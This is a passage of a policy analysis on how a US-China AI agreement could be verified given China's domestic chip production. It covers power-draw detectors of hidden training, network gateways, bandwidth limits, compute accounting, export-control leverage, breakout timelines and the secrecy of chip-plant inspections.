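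A detector that worked on any chip would save much of this effort. Rahman and Tajdari trained one on data from nine Nvidia chip models, and it distinguished AI training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. When they left one chip model out of the training data, the detector still recognized undisguised work on that model at least 99.4 percent of the time. Detectors trained on a single chip model were much less reliable, and those trained on a consumer chip were often wrong more than half the time on data center chips.

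These results can't show whether a detector trained on Nvidia chips would work on an Ascend. The data also came from counters inside the chips, so inspectors would again have to trust the chipmaker. External sensors have problems too. Kimpson tested two published versions of an earlier detector on the H200 recordings. One flagged all the permitted prompt reading as training, and the other missed one hidden training run entirely.

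Most of these tests were on single chips or servers. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) extends the idea to a meter for a whole data center, but it uses simulated power data.

### How much work could a meter miss?

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, asked how much extra computation an operator could hide if inspectors knew only the total energy used. An operator can run the declared work in an unusually efficient way and spend the energy it saves on something else:

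**hidden operations ≤ energy the declared work leaves free ÷ energy per hidden operation**

On an Nvidia A100, the energy per operation ranged from 0.8 picojoules for the least energy-intensive 8-bit operations to 19.5 for the most energy-intensive 32-bit ones. Hidden work also needs free time on the chip. The A100 does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit, so an operator that does its declared 16-bit work in half the available time can use the other half to do as many hidden 8-bit operations as the chip could do 16-bit operations in the whole period.

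Kimpson and colleagues showed that an operator could hide work equal to at least 41% of the chip's capacity for declared work, and they calculated an upper limit of 116%. Power meter readings are therefore weak evidence on their own.

Re-running the declared work and measuring its energy use would lower the limit to 0.34 if the inspectors' chips behaved almost like the operator's. Kimpson and colleagues estimate a limit of about 0.54 if the two came from different makers, though the size of that difference is an assumption. In a data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents, the gap between those limits would equal 20,000 H100-equivalents. Kimpson and colleagues have not shown that the single-chip result applies to a whole site, as this calculation assumes, but the calculation gives inspectors a second reason to keep Ascends in the trusted facility.

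Inspectors would also need to know how fast the operator's chips were running, because chips use more energy per operation at higher speeds and voltages. No method of checking the speed from outside is ready, and without one the limit goes back up to about 1. If inspectors knew the speed, the limit could fall as low as 0.06 under further assumptions, mainly that the hidden work resembled ordinary language-model calculations. A government trying to cheat might run a different kind of calculation.

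### Recording the network and slowing it down

A hidden training run is of little use if the trained model can't leave the data center. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that would hash everything entering or leaving a data center. Inspectors could later demand the files behind randomly chosen hashes and check them in a trusted facility. With 3,200 random checks, they would have a 96 percent chance of catching an operator that had misreported one record in a thousand, regardless of how much data passed through the gateway.

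The gateway doesn't need a processor that both sides trust, because optical splitters copy the light in a fiber and let each government check what the other's equipment sends. The gateway also rewrites parts of the traffic that could carry secret messages, such as the timing of packets. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration model in a few months. The gateway would work in much the same way for Ascend and Nvidia chips, because data centers almost everywhere use Ethernet for outside traffic.

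The links inside a cluster are much harder to monitor. Baker and colleagues put the traffic between servers at around 100 gigabytes a second and between chips at around a terabyte a second. A one-terabyte disk would fill in about ten seconds at the lower rate, so the taps could store only samples. Nvidia's fast links between chips are proprietary and Huawei has its own, so inspectors would need different taps and software to interpret the traffic on each.

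*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes slowing some of the links between chips. In its example, 128 chips have fast links to one another but a very slow connection to everything else. That connection can carry the small amount of data in text, so the chips can still run a finished model. Joining a larger training run would be difficult because the chips would have to exchange corrections to the model's parameters with other groups, which takes much more data.

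For a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, one complete exchange of corrections is 2 terabytes. A connection of 10 megabytes a second would take over two days to transfer that much, although it could carry more than three million tokens a second at three bytes each. If the lab compressed the corrections a hundredfold, the exchange would take only about half an hour. Better methods of distributed training would therefore force inspectors to set lower limits on connection speed.

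Scher and colleagues include bandwidth limits in their draft treaty, alongside re-running and possible limits on chip speed and number formats. A bandwidth limit can apply to any chip and doesn't require access to the lab's code, but it would disrupt Huawei's systems more than Nvidia's because Huawei's link more chips together. Inspectors would have to divide a CloudMatrix 384 into three groups of 128 chips and a full Atlas 950 into 64 such groups, while an Nvidia NVL72 already fits within one.

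Beijing would probably object to a limit on the number of chips in a group. A limit on the group's computing power would be fairer. A group with the power of 128 H100s could contain about 165 Ascend 910Cs or 260 of the newer 950DTs, but Huawei would still have to split up its largest systems.

### What carries over to Ascends

The tests described above used Nvidia chips or other hardware, not Ascends, so the last column below is inferred from how each method works.

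| Method | What stays the same | Extra work for Ascends |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes and random sampling | The whole procedure | Almost none |
| Gateway at the edge of the data center | The design, wherever outside traffic uses Ethernet | Installation and testing |
| Slow links between groups of chips | The principle | Dividing Huawei's large systems |
| Taps inside a cluster | The aim | New taps and software for Huawei's links |
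| Power patterns | The sensors and the method of learning | New recordings and tests for each chip design |
| Re-running | The sampling and the comparison | Ascends in the trusted facility, or software that gives identical results on both chips |

### The same threshold on different chips

A treaty that limits training operations needs a way to count them that doesn't depend on the chip. Estimates based on a chip's peak speed are unreliable because that speed depends on the number format. An A100, for example, can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second or 624 trillion 8-bit ones. Counting every operation the hardware performs is also unreliable, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory.

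The formula for the Chinese lab's run avoids both problems. Multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of tokens gives 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, whether the lab uses Ascends or Nvidia chips. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, inspectors would count only the ones it uses. Re-running samples of the work would help confirm that the lab declared the right model and amount of data.

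Negotiators would still have to decide whether an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one. The simplest rule is to count every operation once. Counting 8-bit operations for less would give labs a reason to switch to them, and Donaghy and colleagues have already trained a small model using 8-bit operations.

To look for hidden work, inspectors would then convert the declared operations into time on the chips:

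**chip-hours needed = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × share of peak achieved)**

The share of peak performance that the chips reach is the difficult part to estimate. Baker and colleagues report that it can range from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the work and the hardware. For Nvidia chips, inspectors can look up what many labs have achieved on similar training runs. They would have far less evidence for Ascend chips.

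The Chinese lab says its chips averaged 30 percent of their top speed, so its run took 30 days. If the chips could average 40 percent, the run needed only 22 days, and the lab could have used the remaining week for a secret run of 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the MIRI draft's ceiling. An honest lab with inefficient software would report the same figures.

Inspectors could run the lab's code on their own Ascends to see what share of the chips' peak speed it reaches, although a test on 600 chips may not show how well 20,000 work together. Huawei could also understate its chips' top speed, which would make a run appear to need more time than it did. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing unfamiliar chips with known ones or, for more precision, taking a few apart layer by layer and working out the speed from the circuits.

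## Bargaining power, secrecy and the ability to walk away

Most of the checks described so far need the consent of the government being inspected. China's chip industry affects what each government would gain by consenting and what it could do if the agreement collapsed. It also gives inspectors a reason to enter factories that Beijing would rather keep closed to outsiders.

### What the two governments have agreed so far

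In May 2026, the two countries agreed to resume official talks on AI after a two-year gap. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced the leaders' agreement after President Trump's visit to Beijing, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The newsletter AI Safety in China noted that the announcement gave no details of what the talks would cover. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. China wanted technical rather than political discussions, Quartz (2026) reported.

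In September, the two governments announced the dialogue in almost the same words. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The main difference is that Washington now calls the technology "super intelligence". The two sides would exchange views on risks and benefits and open a channel for communicating about incidents. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out that the White House didn't define an incident. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said the talks must not "drift toward global governance", which would probably rule out a joint inspectorate with access to American data centers.

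Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed on some minimum safeguards for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said the next day they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither side has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Counting chips couldn't verify the military commitment, because the same chips can run a weapons system whether or not an officer approves its decisions.

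None of these agreements provides for inspections. On the American side, Vice President JD Vance has mainly expressed doubt about verification. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* recounts an interview in which Vance was asked whether the United States would pause AI development if the risks became intolerable. He said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too.

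In July 2026, Xi called for "technological monitoring", along with laws, early warning and emergency response. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) counts the speech as evidence that Beijing wants to coordinate. But Xi seems to have been describing what countries should do at home, not inviting foreign inspectors.

Chinese scholars have been more specific. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies center at Tsinghua University, admits that Beijing has not publicly set out an agenda for the talks, leaving the United States to propose much of it. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao 2026) recommends starting with emergency contacts in each government and a joint technical working group.

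In June, the same center published Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026). In one essay, Sun Chenghao lists verification and the lack of trust among the obstacles to arms-control talks, and advises working on less sensitive subjects in the meantime. In another, Qi Haotian writes that neither country is likely to give up an advantage in military AI on its own initiative. The center has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks with the Brookings Institution since 2019, so its scholars may well be more open to cooperation than the ministries are.

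The officials who attend the talks may not be able to make commitments on behalf of the chip industry. China's industry ministry oversees that industry but was only a supporting agency in the earlier AI dialogue, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes a similar problem in both countries, where the people who know most about testing AI models often have no authority over policy.

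### What Washington could withhold

Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to slow down on terms that keep it permanently in second place. They want Washington to be ready to throttle China's AI development, presumably by cutting its access to computing power, and to offer to drop that threat in exchange for a slowdown by both countries.

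This works only if Chinese developers need what Washington can withhold, and executives at two of them have said that they do. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes a vice president of Tencent's cloud business as saying in 2025 that the shortage of GPUs and computing resources was the company's most severe problem. A year earlier, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said that bans on advanced chips were his company's problem and that money never had been. Both statements predate much of Huawei's growth, but Chinese companies would hardly have kept smuggling and renting so many Nvidia chips if they had enough of their own.

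Beijing must also believe that the restrictions would end if it cooperated. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, does not propose ending them in return. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) proposes that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones while "taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) sums up the plan as coordinating with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". If Washington keeps the controls whatever Beijing does, it can still use them to protect the American lead, but not to reward China for accepting inspections.

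Chinese reactions to the first essay were hostile. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that Guo said fearmongering and confrontation would only disrupt global AI governance, and that the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". In the same article, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asks what cooperation on safety would look like to Beijing while the United States was restricting its access to computing power.

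Amodei could reply that China would still gain something, because American companies would slow down too and a disaster caused by AI would hurt both countries. American supporters of tight controls also have a reason not to trade them away. Rhodium Group summarizes their case as being that the United States can risk slowing its own development only if China slows down in parallel. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping the controls, since it competes with Chinese labs that would have more chips without them.

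### Does the leverage shrink?

The more chips China makes, the less it loses when Washington withholds others. Rhodium Group's projections of the compute gap give a rough measure of that loss. If American compute is the same whichever policy Washington chooses, strict controls would reduce the compute China could otherwise use in 2027 by about half. In 2030, the reduction would be about 40 percent if Chinese production grew quickly, but about 70 percent if it grew slowly. So American leverage could grow for several years if SMIC and CXMT have trouble expanding.

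Some US leverage would also shift from chips to the machines that make them. Chinese plants still need foreign equipment and maintenance, which Washington and its allies can withhold. But plants can keep using the machines they already have, so a cutoff would take longer to hurt China than a ban on finished chips.

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argued that tighter controls would speed up China's move to its own chips and waste a chance to keep the country dependent on American ones. Chinese buyers who can't get Nvidia's chips do give Huawei a larger market. But CNAS (2025) calls it unrealistic to expect China to stay "hooked" on American technology, given Beijing's determination to become self-reliant. Beijing's restrictions on the H20 and H200 support this view. Huawei would have had government help in its home market even if Washington had allowed Nvidia to export every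 chip to China.

Those restrictions make chip sales less useful as a reward, because Beijing has little reason to make concessions for chips that it is keeping out itself. When Washington decided to allow H200 exports, Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested limiting the numbers and using each shipment as leverage. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) complained that the United States was getting little in return for chips China didn't even want. Chinese companies do want them, though, so Beijing's refusal hurts them, and a worse shortage might change its mind.

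Washington has also traded some of this leverage for money. In August 2025, it let Nvidia and AMD resume sales of some AI chips to China in exchange for 15 percent of the revenue, according to *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026). The deal shows that American chip controls are negotiable, which Goldstein and Salib's plan requires. But it also gave Beijing a reason to expect another relaxation of the controls without accepting any limits on AI.

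China can also make threats. Rhodium Group sees Washington's reversal of the H20 ban partly as an admission that Chinese pressure, including export licensing for critical raw materials, works. Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) reports that by the end of 2025, Washington was holding back new controls and sanctions because it feared upsetting the trade truce. That fear had evidently faded by November 2026, when the Commerce Department restricted remote access to American chips days before the Shenzhen meeting. The two sides still agreed to keep the truce, according to BigGo Finance. Raw materials give Beijing some protection, but less than they seemed to a year earlier.

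### Would China accept second place?

A country that buys all its AI chips abroad has little to offer in a negotiation about computing power, because its suppliers can restrict its access without its consent. Once it can make large numbers of its own chips, its promise to stop making them is worth concessions. By this argument, Huawei's growth gives Washington a reason to negotiate that it didn't have when nearly all of China's AI chips came from Nvidia.

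Domestic production would also make a deal less risky for China, so it could sign an agreement that it didn't fully trust. Suppose both countries froze their stocks of AI chips, and the United States left the agreement three years later. Without its own plants, China would have lost three years of purchases and would have no way to respond, whereas with them it could at least start adding to its stock again.

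China's willingness to agree depends largely on what the agreement limits. A freeze on chips would preserve the American lead, which Parrack puts at 9 to 1. A ceiling on the size of training runs, as in the MIRI draft treaty, would be the same for both countries and would remove most of the advantage of having more chips. Beijing would presumably prefer the ceiling. Amodei wrote in his September essay that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead, but Goldstein and Salib think China will refuse an agreement that preserves that lead.

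But a China that can supply itself also needs a deal less. If its leaders expect the gap to narrow to 5 to 1 or 3 to 1 by 2030, as it does in most of Rhodium Group's scenarios, they might prefer to wait and negotiate from a stronger position, because a freeze today would prevent all of that progress. Washington has the opposite incentive, to reach a deal soon, since it would get better terms before Chinese production grew.

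Some Chinese officials may also be wary of the Cold War precedent. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* recounts an exchange between its writer and a counterpart in Beijing. The writer said that Washington and Moscow had taken more than a decade to build up nuclear cooperation after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." This is one anecdote from an opinion column, but a weaker power could reasonably worry that arms control would lock in its weakness.

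How willing the United States is to accept a deal depends on how long a lead in AI would last. Daley argues that mutual warning is most plausible when neither side can be certain that a temporary lead will become permanent. If a large enough lead brought a lasting and decisive advantage, the country behind might welcome monitoring, but the leader would have no reason to join. Chinese chip production makes it harder for Washington to be confident of staying far enough ahead. That could make the United States more willing to negotiate, even as it makes China less willing.

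Washington might also overestimate what China can do. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, argues that people who think China will win if the United States slows down have misread Beijing's capabilities. He compares their fear to that of the 1950s, when American politicians greatly exaggerated the number of Soviet missiles. An overestimate could push Washington toward a deal, but it could just as easily persuade Congress that slowing down was too dangerous. A reliable count of Chinese chips would help to settle the argument, but Beijing might not want one if the true number were low.

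### How long would it take to rebuild?

Breakout means leaving or breaking an agreement and quickly building up the forbidden capacity. A country with working chip plants can replace what it gave up without finding a foreign seller. Scher and colleagues want a coalition led by the United States and China to restrict AI training, and their draft agreement would halt production only at plants whose chips inspectors couldn't track. The other plants could keep working, so both countries would still be able to rebuild.

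The time it would take is simple to calculate:

**months to rebuild = chips given up ÷ chips made per month**

Both quantities must be in H100-equivalents. IFP estimated Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 155,000 to 400,000 H100s. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million Ascends is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s. The table applies these rates to a single large cluster and to two totals from ChinaTalk's count in early 2026.

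| Chips to replace (H100-equivalents) | At 155,000 a year | At 400,000 a year | At 880,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cluster of 100,000 | 8 months | 3 months | 6 weeks |
| All Chinese-made chips (904,000) | 70 months | 27 months | 12 months |
| All AI chips inside China (1.8 million) | 140 months | 54 months | 25 months |

The slowest rate is probably too low, given how many chips IDC says Huawei shipped in the first half of 2026 alone. Other Chinese designers would add to the total. But output could fall after a breakout if foreign companies stopped servicing the plants and smugglers stopped delivering memory. If an agreement had closed the plants, China would first have to reopen them.

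After rebuilding, China would need about four months to train a model using 10²⁷ operations on 100,000 H100-equivalents, on Scher and colleagues' assumptions. Once the plants were running normally, the whole breakout, including training, would take five or six months at Epoch AI's estimated production rate and about a year at IFP's lowest. The United States couldn't tell which estimate was right without the factory access that would have ended with the agreement.

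Chip factories matter much less if the agreement leaves existing chips where they are. A government that expelled the inspectors could switch its declared data centers to forbidden work the same day. With 1.8 million H100-equivalents already installed, even production at Epoch AI's rate would add only about 4 percent a month. Under the MIRI draft's lower ceiling of 10²⁴ operations, a thousand H100s could complete a forbidden run in 12 days. Domestic production would greatly affect breakout only if China had destroyed its chips or moved them abroad, or if the two countries kept racing for years afterwards.

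The United States could rebuild far faster than China. IFP estimates the US chip supply in 2026 at about 17 million H100-equivalents, and five or six weeks of that supply would be enough to replace every AI chip in China. For Beijing, American breakout is the greater danger, and Chinese factories are a partial defense against it. An agreement that restricted only Chinese plants would leave China with no way to respond if Washington walked out. Because American breakout depends on TSMC, Beijing might ask for limits on plants in Taiwan as part of any limit on its own.

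Chinese production would also weaken the punishment for cheating. Daley suggests escalating penalties, such as tougher inspections and then a loss of market access. If an embargo were the whole penalty and domestic chips halved the harm it did to China, the chance of detection that Parshall's model requires could rise from 50 to 67 percent. Inspectors would have to catch cheating more reliably to make up for the weaker threat, or the two governments would have to agree on penalties that don't involve chips.

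### What inspectors would learn in a chip plant

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have tried to explain why arms control is so rare. In Daley's account of their work, a government needs enough access to judge whether its rival is complying, but that access can also reveal weaknesses in the rival that the government could exploit in a later crisis or war. This problem is worst when the government can't learn enough from outside and permitted and forbidden work happen in the same building.

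Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missile silos with fermenters. A silo is relatively easy to recognize from above, but a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and its owner may have unrelated trade secrets. Daley puts AI data centers between the two. An advanced Chinese chip plant is closer to the fermenter, because it makes phone processors on the same equipment as AI processors and its methods are among the country's most valuable industrial secrets.

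Washington can't count Huawei's chips from export records, so it may need inspections to verify how many there are. Domestic production also adds secrets that an inspection could expose, even if the inspectors only want to count the chips.

A count of the chips can reveal a plant's yield, because inspectors can run the formula for domestic output in reverse. If they count 960,000 chips leaving the plant in the earlier example, which uses 60,000 wafers a year, they can calculate a yield of 40 percent, ignoring losses in packaging. They don't have to enter the wafer plant if they can estimate the number of wafers from satellite images and equipment sales. Repeating the calculation every month would show how fast the plant was improving and whether the latest export controls had slowed it.

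Inspectors would learn even more if they opened some of the chips to confirm that they were AI processors, because a laboratory can also identify who made the memory. Epoch AI estimates that half a million of Huawei's chips for 2026 use foreign memory, some of it smuggled. Inspectors might also find more American machines in the wafer plants, like those that CSIS's sources traced to SMIC's most advanced plant. An inspector who recorded these machines would be collecting evidence for new sanctions.

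CSIS's findings about SMIC show that some of these secrets are already known. But an exact monthly figure for a plant's yield would be more useful to a rival than a rumor that it is 20 or 40 percent. Inspectors would also learn about previously unnoticed suppliers.

China would have less to hide to avoid American sanctions as its plants replaced foreign machines with Chinese ones. But the plants' own methods would remain secret, and Chinese toolmakers would have new methods to protect.

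### Why better inspections can make agreement harder

Daley worries that secrecy and doubt could reinforce each other. Suppose Beijing refuses to let inspectors record the number of wafers because that would reveal the yield. The inspectors then have only the count of finished chips, with nothing to compare it against. Critics in Washington point out that China could have hidden some chips before the count, and demand access to the wafer plant. Beijing was trying to avoid that access, so it becomes more suspicious and offers less.

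Better AI analysis could help inspectors find missing chips, but it could also extract more secrets from the same data. Beijing would have to consider what American analysts might infer years later from records they had stored. Daley concludes that better monitoring could leave the two sides less room for agreement.

How much doubt a government will accept is partly a political choice. In early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. Neither number came from a scientific calculation, according to Daley, who draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. American opponents of the ban stressed a real method of muffling explosions in underground caverns and assumed conditions that made it easy. Opponents of an AI agreement could similarly assume the highest chip yield anyone had reported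 and treat the extra chips this implied as a secret stockpile.

Daley's main remedy is what he calls filterability. A system should report whether a country is complying without revealing much else, and the country under inspection should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. At a chip plant, a sealed counter could show Washington whether the number of chips shipped matched the number registered at declared data centers, without revealing the total. Beijing would still need to inspect the counter, and Washington would need some assurance that every chip passed through it.

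Researchers have reduced leaks of this kind in six small verification tasks, but nobody has shown that their methods would work for a whole agreement against a government's intelligence services. Washington could still combine even a perfect counter's reports with satellite images or stolen documents.

### Would a promise not to use the evidence be credible?

Washington could promise not to base sanctions on anything inspectors found, but Beijing would have good reasons to doubt that promise. Congress could pass new controls despite the president's promise. The Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan could also act on the information unless they had made the same promise, and companies might sue over stolen technology.

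Beijing also couldn't tell whether Washington had kept its word. Suppose inspectors saw smuggled American machines at a SMIC plant in March, and Washington sanctioned the company that supplied them in June. American officials could say that an industry source had told them, as happened with the machines CSIS described, and Beijing couldn't check whether this was true.

Recent events would make a promise to keep inspections separate from export controls harder to believe. In early September, Xiao advised both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. Washington did the opposite with its November rule on remote access, which the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote and directed, according to Rhodium Group. Treasury Secretary Bessent had also led the American effort to set up the AI incident channel. If the same officials handled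 both inspections and export controls, that promise would be very hard to believe.

Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends keeping talks about export controls separate from talks about AI risk, and leaving red lines until the two sides have rebuilt some trust. Keeping the talks separate is sensible for an incident hotline, which doesn't require factory visits, but it would stop working once inspectors had to count chips at plants full of export-controlled machines.

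An amnesty would be more convincing than a promise to keep inspectors' findings secret. Before the first inspection, Washington and its allies could agree not to punish China for past purchases of machines and memory, so inspectors would find less worth reporting. Congress would probably object to forgiving years of violations, and Chinese companies might rush to buy more before the cutoff date. The amnesty would also have to cover repairs and spare parts, or the dispute would resume when a machine broke.

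Beijing's best protection would be its ability to retaliate by expelling the inspectors, or threatening to, after any sanction that seemed to be based on their work. This would discourage Washington from abusing the inspections as long as it valued them more than further sanctions. But Beijing could also use an unrelated sanction as an excuse to leave the agreement. A joint panel that reviewed each complaint might help to determine whether a sanction was based on the inspections, provided both governments let it see the evidence.

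Daley would start with joint tests, before either government commits to a treaty position. The Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas later used in the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks that would be too slow for AI and suggests short rounds of experiments, which could begin unofficially. For chip counting, engineers from both countries could test a sealed counter at a plant that makes older chips, where a leak would matter less. This would fit China's stated preference for technical talks, and neither government would have to promise anything about sanctions first.
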